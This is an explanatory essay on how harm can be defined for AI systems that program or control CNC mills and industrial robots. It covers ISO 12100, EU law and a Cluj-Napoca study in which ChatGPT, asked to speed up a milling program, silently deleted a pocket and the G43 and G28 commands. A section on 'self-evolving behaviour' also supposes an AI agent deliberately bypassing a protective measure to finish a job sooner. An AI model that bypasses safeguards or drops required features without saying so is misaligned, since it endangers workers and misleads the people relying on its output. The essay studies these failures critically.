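# Defining physical harm for AI that controls industrial machines

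## What a machine controller can and cannot know about injury

A computer numerical control (CNC) machine is a machine tool whose motions follow a program. Factories use CNC milling machines, lathes and routers to cut parts out of metal, wood and plastic. Often an industrial robot loads the raw material and removes the finished parts. These machines move with enough force to crush or cut a person, and factories have long relied on barriers, switches and trained operators to keep people out of their way.

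AI systems now help run industrial machines, so people have to spell out what counts as harm, which workers on the shop floor could mostly leave unsaid. In machinery safety, harm means physical injury or damage to health, and a person can apply that definition without much thought. A controller works on numbers from sensors, so a rule such as "do not harm people" has no effect on the machine until someone restates it as a condition on those numbers. Standards committees, inventors, computer scientists and AI developers have all tried to do this. Their conditions differ a good deal and include a speed limit, a distance, contact with skin, and a proof about the geometry of a cut.

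### From program to motion

On a milling machine, a powered shaft called the spindle turns a cutting tool while a clamp holds the raw material, or stock, on a table. Motors move the table or the spindle, and each direction in which they can move or turn it is called an axis. A simple mill has three axes. A door usually closes off the working area. This door is a guard, a physical barrier that keeps people from a hazard. A hazard is any potential source of harm, such as the moving axis behind the door.

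The program is usually written in G-code, a language of short commands. The line "G1 X50 F200" moves the tool in a straight line to 50 millimetres on the X axis at a feed rate, or speed, of 200 millimetres a minute.

*Introduction to CNC systems*, published by the OPC Foundation, an industry body that sets data standards for factory equipment, describes what happens to such a line. The CNC kernel, the core of the control software, decodes the line, plans a path and turns the path into setpoints, which are target values for the motors. Each motor has a drive, an electronic unit that compares the motor's actual current, velocity and, in most cases, position with the setpoints and corrects any difference. A programmable logic controller, a computer that runs alongside the kernel, handles on-and-off operations, such as starting the lubrication at a certain moment.

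Path planning involves trade-offs, but they don't concern people. *Lexicographic optimization for real-time CNC feedrate planning with coupled orientation handling* (Xu and Verl, 2026) describes a method that plans the feed rate along a toolpath by balancing finishing time against smoothness of motion, neither of which would change if a hand lay on the path. The method handled 100,000 checkpoints in 14 seconds on an old desktop processor, and the resulting finishing time was more than 15 percent shorter than with an industrial CNC kernel.

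Machine builders keep safety monitoring separate from ordinary machine control. It can run in a separate box, but on many CNC machines it is a second set of computations inside the control and the drives. Siemens' *SINUMERIK 840D sl*, a safety manual from 2011, describes at least two independent computers, with different hardware and software, that run the same safety functions and continually compare their results. A safety function is one whose failure can immediately increase risk, which is the probability of harm combined with its severity. If a monitored value goes out of bounds, the system can brake the drives or cut off their energy. The Japanese manufacturer FANUC currently sells *Dual Check Safety*, which also has two channels and monitors input and output signals and the axis and spindle motors.

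The safety functions have names like safe torque off, safely limited speed and safe direction. One that Siemens lists for its drives sends a signal once a speed has dropped below a chosen limit, so that the machine can release the door. An interlock, which prevents dangerous motion while a guard is open, can use such signals. The signals are reliable, and each describes a part of the machine.

### What the measurements leave out

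EMQX's *DMG MORI*, a guide to collecting data from that manufacturer's machine tools, gives sample data from one machine. The X axis is at −40.139 with a load of 6, the program is active, and the part counter is at 17. A fuller list would add speeds, motor currents, alarms and the state of the door, but it would still include no data about people.

Some of these values do relate to people. An open door may mean that a person is reaching in, or only that someone left it open. Motor current rises when a tool or an axis meets resistance, but a hand resists a cutter far less than steel does, so the change in current from an injury could easily be lost in the normal variation of a heavy cut. After an accident, the log may contain a load spike and an emergency stop, but it would contain much the same if the tool had hit the clamp.

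Factories can add sensors that detect people. FANUC has demonstrated a robot that avoids people, and according to Robotics 24/7's *FANUC, strengthens NVIDIA collaboration with further simulation platform integrations*, a newer NVIDIA computer gave that system more than 7.5 times the computing power for AI. A system like this can estimate where a person is, which is much more information than a door switch provides. But it doesn't measure injury, and a crushed finger and a near miss can look very similar from a camera above the machine.

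### Where AI enters

The most developed use of AI with these machines is writing their programs. *MillBill* (2026) is an AI agent that works from a digital design of a part. A language model chooses the operations, tools and cutting parameters, then conventional geometric software generates the toolpaths, simulates the cut and returns any errors to the language model for correction. In simulations of 100 test parts, 97.4 percent of the target surface was within 0.1 millimetres of the design. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which wrote its own geometry code, reached 94.3 percent. Commercial software is also adding such agents. For the September 2026 trade show IMTS, Cimatron, which makes programming software for machine shops, announced an agent that generates complete three-axis toolpaths.

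*MillBill*'s score is a good example of something a computer can evaluate, but it rates only the part. The simulation leaves out clamping, collisions between the tool and fixtures, the machine's travel limits, vibration and tool wear. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) points out that a flawless program can still cause a collision, because the outcome depends on the state of the machine that day. Someone may have moved a fixture or loaded a thicker piece of stock.

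AI can also change speed and feed, sometimes at a person's request before cutting starts and sometimes without a request during the cut. Metrology News reported ahead of the same show that Mastercam Copilot lets machinists alter feed rates and spindle speeds across many operations by voice or text, and that it asks for confirmation. *Real-Time AI-Driven Milling Digital Twin Towards Extreme Low-Latency* (2025) describes a system that acts without a request, using a digital twin, a computer model that sensors on the machine keep up to date. Software sends its decisions to the controller as machine code, and feedback from sensors monitoring the cut updates the controller while the tool is still in the metal.

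Secard (2026), in *LLM Interface for CNC Machines, Robots*, reported on Acteris, a Trener Robotics product that lets people instruct machine-loading robots in ordinary conversation. FANUC America, in *FANUC Accelerates Physical AI in Industrial Robotics, Leveraging NVIDIA Technologies* (2026), described robots that take voice commands and generate Python code from them. FANUC has also worked with Google on an agent, built on Gemini Enterprise, that it says interprets ambiguous spoken or typed instructions, links them with camera images and operates the robots. The company showed the system in May 2026 and had already shipped more than 1,000 robots for AI applications of this general kind, according to Industrial News' *FANUC links Google AI to robotics*.

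In principle, the safety functions can stay underneath all of these systems and stop the machine whatever the AI commands. There is good reason to keep that layer conventional, because nobody can yet argue in the usual way that a system is safe if it learned its behaviour from data. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the IET, a British professional body for engineers, explains that engineers have traditionally made this argument by proving that a system behaves deterministically and that this behaviour is safe throughout. But a conventional layer enforces only the conditions that somebody wrote into it, so somebody still has to work out what those conditions should be.

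### What "machine-readable" demands

A predicate is a condition that a computer can evaluate as true or false from the data it has. "The door is open and the spindle is turning" is a predicate for almost any modern mill. A definition of harm must be reducible to predicates to govern a machine.

The data therefore has to exist in the machine, and the controller has to evaluate it in time to stop the motion. If an axis moves at 10 metres a minute, the sensor and controller together take 50 milliseconds to react, and the axis then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels about 8 millimetres before braking begins and another 7 before it stops. A predicate that becomes true when a hand is 10 millimetres from the tool is therefore too late, because the axis needs about 15 millimetres to stop. EMQX's guide gives one second as an example interval for data collection, and at that interval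 the same axis would travel about 17 centimetres between readings.

Real machines complicate that sum. Siemens warns that an axis may overshoot a limit before the system responds. The simplest kind of stop, which only removes power, lets an axis or spindle coast, and a hanging load can accelerate it. If two power transistors fail at once, a stationary axis can jump, by about 1.6 millimetres in one of the manual's examples. The manual also states that the safety system cannot detect programming errors by the machine's manufacturer. If somebody enters the wrong speed limit, both computers will use it, so comparing their results will not reveal the mistake.

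A predicate can also be computable and prompt but still useless. One that is always false never interrupts work but misses every injury, while one that is always true prevents all injuries from motion because the machine never moves. Every serious proposal falls between these extremes. False alarms reduce production, and a device that halts the machine ten times a shift for nothing also gives operators a reason to bypass it.

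Suppose an AI system that controls the mill is instructed not to injure anyone, and the next line of the program moves the table 80 millimetres to the left. The system has the axis positions, the motor loads, the spindle speed and the state of the door, which is open because an operator is setting up a job. The move will injure the operator if their hand is in the gap that the table is about to close, but not if they have stepped back to pick up a gauge. The data is identical in both cases, so any test computed from it will give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. A more capable model could perhaps estimate how often operators have a hand there at this point in a set-up, but that wouldn't establish where this operator's hand is.

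Engineers instead write rules about a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of harm. For example, a controller can check many times a second that no axis moves faster than a set speed while the door is open. But following this rule is not the same as preventing harm, because the machine can crush a hand while moving slower than the limit, and exceeding the limit injures no one if the building is empty.

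### Six situations on one milling machine

A proxy tends to look good when tested against the accident its designers had in mind, so comparing proxies requires a fixed set of cases, including some the designers probably didn't consider. The cases could involve a three-axis mill with a sliding door, a clamp on the table, coolant spraying over the cut and a robot that loads the stock.

1. A hand is between the spindle and the clamp while the door is open. This is the case from the example above, and most people would think of it first. The controller has the door state and the speed of every axis, but not the hand.

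2. The tool breaks and a fragment flies outwards. The edge of a 50-millimetre cutter at 10,000 revolutions a minute moves at about 26 metres a second, so a piece of it crosses half a metre in roughly 19 milliseconds. The motor load may well change at the moment of the break. Stopping the spindle then does nothing about the fragment, and only a guard that was already closed can help.

3. The machine cuts a part wrongly, and the part breaks in use months later and injures someone who has never been near the factory. Here the controller's data could contain the cause. *MillBill*'s simulation detects gouges, places where the tool has cut more than 0.1 millimetres too deep, and even its own programs left them on about half a percent of the surface on average. Whether a given gouge matters depends on what the part is for, and neither the G-code nor the sensors carry that information.

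4. An axis has stopped with a person trapped under it. Speed is zero, and any rule that only limits speed is satisfied. The injury may be getting worse all the same, and freeing the person may require the machine to move. On a vertical axis, cutting the power can let the load sink further.

5. An operator works beside the machine for years, in its noise and in the fine mist that the coolant forms. Hearing and lungs suffer gradually. No single minute in the log differs from any other, and the control of an ordinary mill includes neither a microphone nor a mist meter.

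6. The machine does its job. A sharp tool tears metal off a block under high load, destroys most of the block on purpose, and harms nobody. By force, speed or damage to objects this is the most violent of the six for nearly the whole working day, and a definition that classes it as harm would shut the factory.

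## Injury or damage to health: the general definition in standards and law

ISO 12100, the basic machinery safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health. Machine builders normally start from this definition, which covers only people, so cutting steel doesn't count as harm. Committees that write standards for particular kinds of machine, such as robots or textile machines, build on ISO 12100, so its definition underlies many of the more detailed rules.

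The 2010 edition is almost certainly still current in December 2026. Its replacement had not come out by June 2026, when a catalogue entry for the European version of the ISO text gave 25 April 2027 as the planned date. The second draft of the replacement, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), dates from October 2025 and keeps the same definition of harm.

### From a moving axis to an injury

ISO distinguishes an injury from the conditions and events that can lead to it. The axes of a mill are hazards whenever they can move, even in an empty building. A hazardous situation is a "circumstance in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard", and on the mill it begins when the operator puts a hand between the spindle and the clamp. A hazardous event is one that can cause harm, such as an axis starting unexpectedly. Harm occurs only if the operator is injured, for example if the axis crushes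 their fingers. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity, so it exists before anything has happened.

A controller has better data on the early steps of this chain than on the injury at the end. Even an unexpected start may show up as a gap between the commanded position and the actual one. A rule that an AI system must not create hazardous situations would therefore be easier to check than a rule against harm. It would also be much stricter, because every set-up with the door open and the drives powered is a hazardous situation, though nearly all of them end without injury.

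The definition of harm also has no lower threshold, so even a scratch from a sharp edge counts as a physical injury. Scratches and deaths are distinguished by severity, which the committee suggests in the draft grading as slight, serious or death, along with a count of how many people a single event could injure. The committee accepts that every product leaves some risk, which designers have to reduce to a tolerable level.

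### What falls outside

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1999), a risk assessment standard numbered ISO 14121, defined harm more widely, as "physical injury and/or damage to health or property". Under that wording, if a program damages the machine by driving the spindle into the clamp while the operator is at lunch, that is harm. It isn't harm under ISO 12100, whose scope leaves out property, domestic animals and the environment. According to a note in the new draft, the same method can work equally well for those other kinds of damage, so the committee has narrowed only the standard's scope.

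A rule against harm in the ISO 12100 sense does not require an AI system that runs a machine to protect an expensive spindle, so the factory needs a second rule for that. The two rules sometimes overlap, because a crash that damages the spindle can also throw out pieces of the tool, and ejection after a breakage is one of ISO's examples of a hazard.

The emergency stop has a wider purpose than preventing harm. The draft defines it as a function for averting or reducing hazards to persons, damage to machinery and damage to work in progress. An operator who presses the button to save a half-finished part is using it correctly, so emergency-stop records used to judge an AI system will include both near-injuries and stops made to save workpieces. The definition also requires a single human action to start the function. If an AI system halts a mill because a camera image looks wrong, the halt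 may be justified, but it isn't an emergency stop under this definition.

The draft covers nearly everyone who could foreseeably be near the machine, including trainees, workers at the next machine, office staff, visitors and children. It is less clear about people far away. If a wrongly cut part breaks months later and injures someone, that injury is harm by the definition. But designers look for hazards during the machine's life, from transport to scrapping, and a hazard zone is a space within or around machinery. The faulty part therefore seems to fall under the rules for the product it went into.

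Designers have to allow for misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour. The draft's examples include carelessness, taking the "path of least resistance" and pressure to keep the machine running. The assessment therefore has to cover an operator bypassing a door switch because it slows the work. It excludes misuse that is illegal or not readily predictable, except for cyber threats that could affect safety.

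### A procedure instead of a test

Under ISO 12100, the designer works out beforehand how a machine could injure someone, following steps in a fixed order. The standard does not provide a way for the machine itself to check whether it is about to injure someone.

The designer begins with the limits of the machine: what it is for, who will use it, what training they will have, how far its parts move and how long they last. For a machine with AI, the limits include restrictions on the AI, such as the type of data used to train it.

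Then the designer lists the hazards for every phase of the machine's life and every task that people perform on it, including setting, changing tools, clearing jams and cleaning. This is how a set-up with the door open gets onto the list. *Safety of Machinery* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of the practical guide ISO/TR 14121-2, describes this step as the most important, because a hazard has to be identified before anyone can take measures against it. A team can start from a checklist of injuries, such as cutting, crushing and hearing loss, and work back to possible causes, but the checklist may be incomplete and an inexperienced team may not notice. Or the team can start from everything that might go wrong and work forward, which is more thorough but can take far too long.

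For each hazardous situation, the designer estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The likelihood depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether a person could avoid or limit the harm. If the risk is too high, the designer has to reduce it in a fixed order. Changes to the design come first. For example, the designer can widen a gap until a hand fits in it safely, narrow it until no part of the body can enter, or limit the force or speed of the moving part. Guards and protective devices come next, and warnings and instructions come last because people may not follow them. After each measure, the designer checks whether it has created a new hazard.

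The process ends at tolerable risk, which ISO defines as the level of risk that at least meets the law and that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. According to a note, this is usually the point where further feasible measures or spending would not reduce the risk significantly. A machine can therefore fully meet the standard and still injure someone.

The controller ends up with only a handful of conditions, such as "no spindle rotation while the door is open". The reasoning behind them stays in the designer's documents. An AI system that later changes the program, the material or the way the robot loads the stock could take the machine outside the limits the designer assumed without violating any of these conditions.

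### One hazard, three answers

Some of these measures depend on the control system, such as a function that stops an axis if it exceeds a set speed while the door is open. The designer then has to decide how reliable that function must be. Another standard, ISO 13849-1, defines five performance levels for this, from a to e. A function at level c may fail dangerously up to about three times in a million hours of operation. The limit is once in a million hours at level d and once in ten million at level e.

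To find the required level, the designer answers three questions about the hazard, each with two possible answers. This is the standard's risk graph, written out as a table:

| Injury | Exposure | Avoiding the harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom or short | Possible | a |
| Slight | Seldom or short | Scarcely possible | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | Possible | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | Scarcely possible | c |
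| Serious | Seldom or short | Possible | c |
| Serious | Seldom or short | Scarcely possible | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | Possible | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | Scarcely possible | e |

Suppose an operator setting up jobs on the mill reaches between the spindle and the clamp five times a shift, for about two minutes each time. The Bureau of Indian Standards guide has a similar graph, with the probability of a hazardous event as a fourth question, and gives thresholds that make the answers more definite.

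Severity is the easy one. A crushed limb is among the guide's examples of a serious injury.

The guide's two exposure categories overlap. Exposure is seldom or short if it happens at most twice a shift or totals less than 15 minutes, and frequent or long if it happens more than twice a shift or totals more than 15 minutes. This operator's five two-minute visits fit both categories, because they exceed two per shift but total only ten minutes, so someone has to choose between them.

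The guide treats avoidance as possible if the parts move slower than 0.25 metres a second and the worker is familiar with the risk and able to notice the danger and react. An axis at 10 metres a minute moves at about 0.17 metres a second, which is slow enough. But the function being assessed is what keeps the axis slow. If it fails, the axis may move much faster, and the operator may have no time to pull back. It makes more sense to assume that the function has failed, because the assessment is meant to determine how much the operator's safety depends on it.

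The required level is c if both questions get the lenient answer, d if one gets the strict answer, and e if both do. For the same mill and operator, the permitted rate of dangerous failures at c is about 30 times the rate at e, and no measurement on the machine would show which level is right. The graph also doesn't supply the speed limit, which for milling machines comes from a separate standard.

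The other methods in the guide leave as much to judgement. One is a grid of severity against probability, in which a serious injury that is "likely" gives a high risk and one that is "unlikely" gives a medium risk. "Likely" means that the injury can occur, and "unlikely" means that it is not likely to occur, so the definitions do little to settle disagreements. Another method adds scores. A severity of 95 and a probability of 80 make 175, which is above the threshold of 160 for high risk. The guide warns that such numbers can seem objective although the scores are highly subjective. Even severity can be hard to judge. A cut can kill if it becomes infected or opens an artery, so death is almost always conceivable, and teams usually choose the worst injury that could realistically occur.

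ISO acknowledged in 1999 that risk assessment relies on judgement, and the Bureau of Indian Standards guide tells readers not to expect different teams to reach the same detailed results. According to the guide, the benefit comes from the discipline of the process rather than from precise results. That reasoning is fair when experienced people go on to design a guard. It is weaker when someone wants to give an AI system the finished risk level as a measure of harm, because the level depends on the team's choices but doesn't show what they were.

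### "Self-evolving behaviour"

The new edition of ISO 12100 will cover the main effects of AI and machine learning on machinery safety, though the draft's passages on AI are short. Its list of reasons why a machine might malfunction includes "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence", alongside software errors, power disturbances and damaged floors. The phrase appears again in a list of causes of hazardous behaviour in control systems, with the example of false negatives or false positives exceeding an acceptable limit. That list also includes systematic failures where people and the AI interact. Self-evolving behaviour is not among the 43 numbered terms the draft defines.

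The example fits a camera system that keeps learning on the job and gradually misses more hands, which an engineer can measure. It fits much less well for a language model that stays the same from day to day but writes one dangerous program, because nothing has evolved. A designer could still classify that case as a software error or a design error. The draft also defines remote programming as creating, modifying or testing active programs from a place without a view of the hazard zones, and the definition doesn't require the programmer to be human.

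An AI agent that deliberately bypasses a protective measure to finish a job sooner is harder to classify. If a worker did this, it would be foreseeable misuse. But the definition of misuse refers to human behaviour, and the alternative is to treat the agent as a malfunctioning part of the machine, even though it may be running on another company's server. The rules on remote control offer some protection. Normally a person at the machine has to activate remote control, and safety functions started at the machine take precedence over commands from elsewhere.

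The draft refers designers to ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021) for more on self-evolving behaviour. This technical report covers machine learning designed to act within specific limits. It doesn't apply to machine learning designed to act beyond specified limits, where the effects can be unpredictable, or to AI in safety systems, such as safety-related sensors. It presumably still covers a system that was designed to stay within its limits but drifted out of them. It doesn't cover a neural network that detects hands and stops the spindle, which is probably the use of AI that would do most to fill the gap in the controller's data.

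### Safety components and serious incidents in EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), protects more than ISO 12100 does. It aims to provide a high level of protection for the health and safety of people and, where appropriate, for domestic animals and property, as well as for the environment where applicable. Article 3 contains 38 definitions but does not define harm. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, according to *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an overview by IBF Solutions, a company that sells safety software.

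This European Union regulation also uses the term "self-evolving" for control systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. If software performs a safety function, the manufacturer must ensure that data on its safety-related decisions is recorded and kept for a year. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.

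A controller can enforce a movement space by comparing every commanded position with the space's boundaries and refusing those outside. The task is harder to define, since "mill this bracket" doesn't specify whether the same job at twice the feed rate is still the same task. A machine that stays within its movement space can still crush a hand that is also inside it.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places extra requirements on high-risk AI systems. An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

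The Machinery Regulation defines the same term more narrowly. The component must be meant to serve a safety function, the manufacturer must sell it separately, and its failure must endanger people. The machine must also be able to work without it or with a normal component in its place. A separately sold camera system that watches for hands would probably meet both definitions. Software inside the mill's control that adjusts the feed rate would not meet the narrower one, because its purpose isn't safety.

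Under the AI Act, the feed-rate software is harder to classify. The 2026 amendment excludes AI systems that serve only non-safety aspects of purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or quality control. The amendment's next paragraph brings back any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. If the software doubles the feed rate by mistake, the cutter may break. The guard should catch the fragments if the door is closed, but it can't if the door is open. The software's legal category may therefore depend on the assumed position of the door, much as the performance level depended on the assumed axis speed.

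The Act calls the harm itself a "serious incident", a term the 2026 amendment left unchanged. It means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition is for people who investigate afterwards, and it overlaps only partly with harm in ISO 12100. A cut finger that needs a plaster is harm but not a serious incident. If an AI system wrecks a large machine in an empty building, that may well be a serious incident even though nobody is hurt.

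Most of the Act's high-risk requirements will now apply to machinery only indirectly. The European Union's 2026 amendment moved machinery to a different part of the Act, and the European Commission has to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including ones that reflect the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents. These requirements have to apply by 2 August 2028, the day the Act's own rules for high-risk AI in other regulated products take effect. EUROGIP, a French body that follows European rules on workplace safety, expects that in principle a manufacturer will not need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the whole machine.

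The technical standards for the AI Act are also late. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI had come out, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. More changes to the Machinery Regulation are coming. Negotiators agreed on a proposal on 9 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The European Parliament describes the proposal as simplifying reporting and harmonising common specifications.

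A manufacturer that sells an AI-controlled mill in the EU in February 2027 will have to keep it within its defined task and movement space, but may have to wait up to 18 months for the more specific requirements on the AI.

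## A language model asked to make a milling program faster

An AI system that rewrites a working milling program can remove a line that kept the tool from running into the table, and the machine's safety functions may not cover the mistake. *CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* (2026) reports such a case at the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca in Romania, where two researchers asked ChatGPT to improve a program and then used the result to cut metal.

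The original program came from SolidCam, a commercial programming package, and made an aluminium car part from a blank of 20 by 45 by 130 millimetres. With the blank in its first position, the mill cut the top face and the outer contour, milled a pocket (a recess in the surface), drilled holes and deburred the edges (removed the sharp slivers left by cutting). After someone turned the part over, the mill only had to cut the new top face and deburr the edges.

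The researchers cut three parts with this program on a Haas VF-3 SS, a three-axis mill. They then gave ChatGPT the code and the drawing, and asked it to rewrite the code for "better quality of the finished product" and to optimise cycle times. Their message contained no other restrictions. In designing the experiment, they assumed that the shape of the part could not change, but they left this out of the message. They cut three more parts with the new program.

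| | SolidCam program | ChatGPT's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | 2 min 39 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Average roughness (Ra) | 0.68 micrometres | 0.11 micrometres |
| Spindle speed, revolutions per minute | 6,000 | 6,500 to 7,500 |
| Feed rate, millimetres per minute | 800 to 2,000 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Pocket | Yes | No |
| Extra holes | None | Four |

The program's running time fell from 2 minutes 39 seconds to 1 minute 45 seconds, a saving of 54 seconds, or 34 percent. The paper's abstract misreports the times as 2.39 and 1.45 minutes and the saving as 37 percent. ChatGPT saved 45 of the 54 seconds by deleting the pocket, which had made up 31 percent of the code. The rest of the job got only 9 seconds faster, or about 8 percent.

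The smoother surface had little practical value, because the drawing allowed a roughness of 3.2 micrometres and the original parts were already well below that. The improvement is also hard to explain, because feed rates mostly rose by more than spindle speeds. Each cutting edge therefore took a thicker cut, which normally leaves a rougher surface. The researchers attribute the improvement to more aggressive cutting parameters, but that doesn't explain why thicker cuts would leave a smoother surface.

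### Two missing commands

ChatGPT also removed G43 and G28, two commands that affect where the tool goes. The researchers put G43 back by hand before cutting, because without it the tool would have broken and ruined the part. The measurements in the table therefore come from the repaired program.

G43 turns on tool length compensation. Cutters differ in length, and the machine stores each one's length in a numbered memory slot. The line "G43 H3 Z0", an example from Yaskawa's *G43, G44, and G49 Tool Length Offset*, adds the stored length of tool 3 to the programmed height and moves the Z axis to 0. Without the command, the machine moves the spindle nose to the height where the tool tip should be, as Machinist Guides' *G43 G-Code* explains.

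Suppose the cutter sticks out 100 millimetres and the program starts with a fast move to 5 millimetres above the blank. With G43, the tip stops at that height, but without it the spindle nose moves toward that height instead, which would put the tip 95 millimetres below the top of a blank 20 millimetres thick. The cutter hits the aluminium at full travel speed and probably breaks, which is most dangerous if an operator has the door open to watch the first part.

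On some controllers, compensation left on by an earlier program might hide the mistake, at least until the next tool change. That is unlikely on a Haas, which turns compensation off at the end of a program or on a reset, according to CNCCookbook's *G49 G-Code*.

G28 sends the machine to its reference position. According to CNCCookbook's *Cracking the Code*, the machine moves at rapid speed and typically passes through an intermediate point, which the programmer can choose so that the tool first rises clear of the clamps. If the command is missing, the cutter may stay a few millimetres above the finished part while the operator reaches in to release it. The next fast sideways move may also start too low and hit a clamp. Other commands can also retract the tool, so a program without G28 isn't necessarily dangerous.

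### Why ChatGPT deleted the pocket

One of the researchers' three explanations is that training rewards language models for short outputs, so ChatGPT treated a request for a shorter cycle as a request for shorter code and removed the longest block, which cut the pocket. They cite no evidence about how OpenAI trained the model. The pocket also took 28 percent of the cycle time, so an attempt to save time would explain the deletion equally well. ChatGPT also added four holes, which is strange if the aim was a shorter program. A better test would use programs whose longest block of code runs quickly, such as one with hundreds of tiny engraving moves and a single slow drilling command.

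They also argue that ChatGPT processed the code as text without understanding the geometry. It kept the arc commands in the deburring passes but deleted the whole pocket, without warning that a feature was missing. The removal of G43 is probably the best evidence for this explanation, because it neither saves cutting time nor improves the finish, the only goals in the message.

The remaining explanation is that the training data favours simplification. Programmers like concise code, examples of "optimisation" often consist of removing things, and G-code online may appear without its drawing. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't examine any training data. Their abstract instead gives a different cause, the absence of manufacturing safety constraints in the model.

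The paper lists the explanations as hypotheses before the experiment and repeats them afterwards as findings, although the experiment could not distinguish between them. Cutting three parts with each program shows how consistently the Haas works, but it provides only one sample of ChatGPT's behaviour. The model was also a free version from late 2024 or early 2025. The experiment shows that such a failure can happen but provides almost no information about how often.

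### Skill and instructions

Language models have become much better at writing G-code. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early test by Šket and colleagues, in which GPT-4 produced more correct toolpaths than GPT-3.5 but could do little beyond simple operations such as drilling. By November 2026, the GPT-6 Astra agent in the *MillBill* simulations could write programs for whole parts, and on more than 20 of them the share of the surface within tolerance rounded to 100 percent. The agent had a budget of two dollars per part and received no feedback on its programs. An agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 83.0 percent under the same conditions.

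Some of the old problems remain. GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.1 percent on one part, where it left excess material over most of the surface. The agents mainly made errors in tool offsets and in converting coordinates for cuts from the side, and some added deburring passes that cut into the part. The simulator may miss the most dangerous mistake from Cluj-Napoca, which was omitting G43, the command that turns on tool length compensation. It treats every coordinate as the position of the tool's tip, which is true on a real mill only with compensation on, so a program without G43 would apparently get the same score.

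A more skilled model would most likely keep the pocket and G43, because removing them makes no sense to anyone who understands the drawing and the machine. But if the request mentions only finish and speed, even a model that understands G-code perfectly has a reason to drop G28, since returning to the reference position takes time. It also has a reason to pass closer to the clamps or raise the feed rate. The researchers expect ChatGPT's higher speeds and feeds to wear out tools faster, though they didn't test this, and a worn tool is more likely to break.

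Experienced programmers add the unstated limits, and a current model may well do so too. *MillBill* doesn't show whether it would, because its agents received the design and a tolerance with the task. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Cluj-Napoca request with a 2026 model.

Adding "and do not hurt anyone" to the request might make a model more careful, but specific instructions would help more: keep every feature on the drawing, turn on length compensation after each tool change, and retract the tool before the program ends. A short script could enforce the length compensation rule by checking that G43 appears before each new tool's first downward move and that the number after H matches the tool number, which Machinist Guides recommends. The script would not detect a wrong length stored in the machine's memory.

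### Checking the code against the machine

The state of the machine matters too, so *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen, 2025) tested whether an AI model could check the code and the machine's display together. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that processes text and images, was given 16 programs, each with a screenshot from a lathe's control panel. Half of the programs contained an error, such as contradictory motion commands, a missing feed value or an unsafe feed.

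The model had to read three indicator lights. One was green if the collet, which grips the workpiece, was clamped. The other two were green if the X and Z axes had found their reference positions. The prompt gave fixed rules for comparing the lights with the code. A program that starts the spindle requires a clamped collet, and a program that moves an axis requires that axis's light to be green.

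Given the full screenshot, GPT-4.1 correctly judged in 11 of the 16 cases whether the code and the machine's state were compatible, and in 12 when the prompt included seven worked examples. It did better on the code alone, getting 14 right without examples and 15 with them. But the examples reduced its correct readings of the collet light from 11 to 5, where guessing would give about 8. Adding a close-up of the lights raised this only to 8. The collet light is probably the most important of the three for an operator, because a lathe spins the workpiece and a loose one can fly out.

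Reading these lights from an image is roundabout, since the control software must already have the three values to display them. A conventional rule in the controller could prevent the spindle from starting while the collet is open. But the study was meant to help people learning to write G-code by hand, who may find a written explanation of the mistake useful.

None of the three lights relates to tool length or the shape of the part, so this check would not have caught the Cluj-Napoca errors. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* proposes a stricter check on AI-written programs, a mathematical guarantee that objects in the workspace do not collide.

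### Injury through a defective part

The researchers saw at a glance that the pocket was missing and rejected the parts. If nobody had looked, the consequences would have depended on what the part was for. A missing pocket matters little if it was only meant to save weight, but if it was meant to make room for a moving lever, the lever may jam. The four extra holes could be worse, because stress concentrates around the edge of a hole, where cracks often start. A bracket with such a hole might hold for two years and then break while somebody is driving.

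The controller had no data indicating a problem while the mill cut these parts, because the program was its only description of the part and the axes followed the program. Leaving out the pocket shortened the cycle and gave the spindle less work, so the change would look like an improvement in a production log.

Measuring the parts afterwards didn't necessarily help either. The researchers used a coordinate measuring machine, which touches a part at many points to determine its dimensions. The parts from ChatGPT's program were closer to the drawing in height and length than the originals. The researchers left the pocket out of the surface finish comparison because only one set of parts had it.

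A computer that has the design can detect a missing pocket. *MillBill*'s simulator places 600,000 points on the surface of the intended part and tests for material at four distances on each side of the surface, up to the tolerance of 0.1 millimetres. If there is material at all four distances outside the surface, the point has excess material. If there is none at any of the four inside, the tool has gouged the part. The score is the share of the surface area with neither error. A missing pocket would show up as excess material over its floor and walls.

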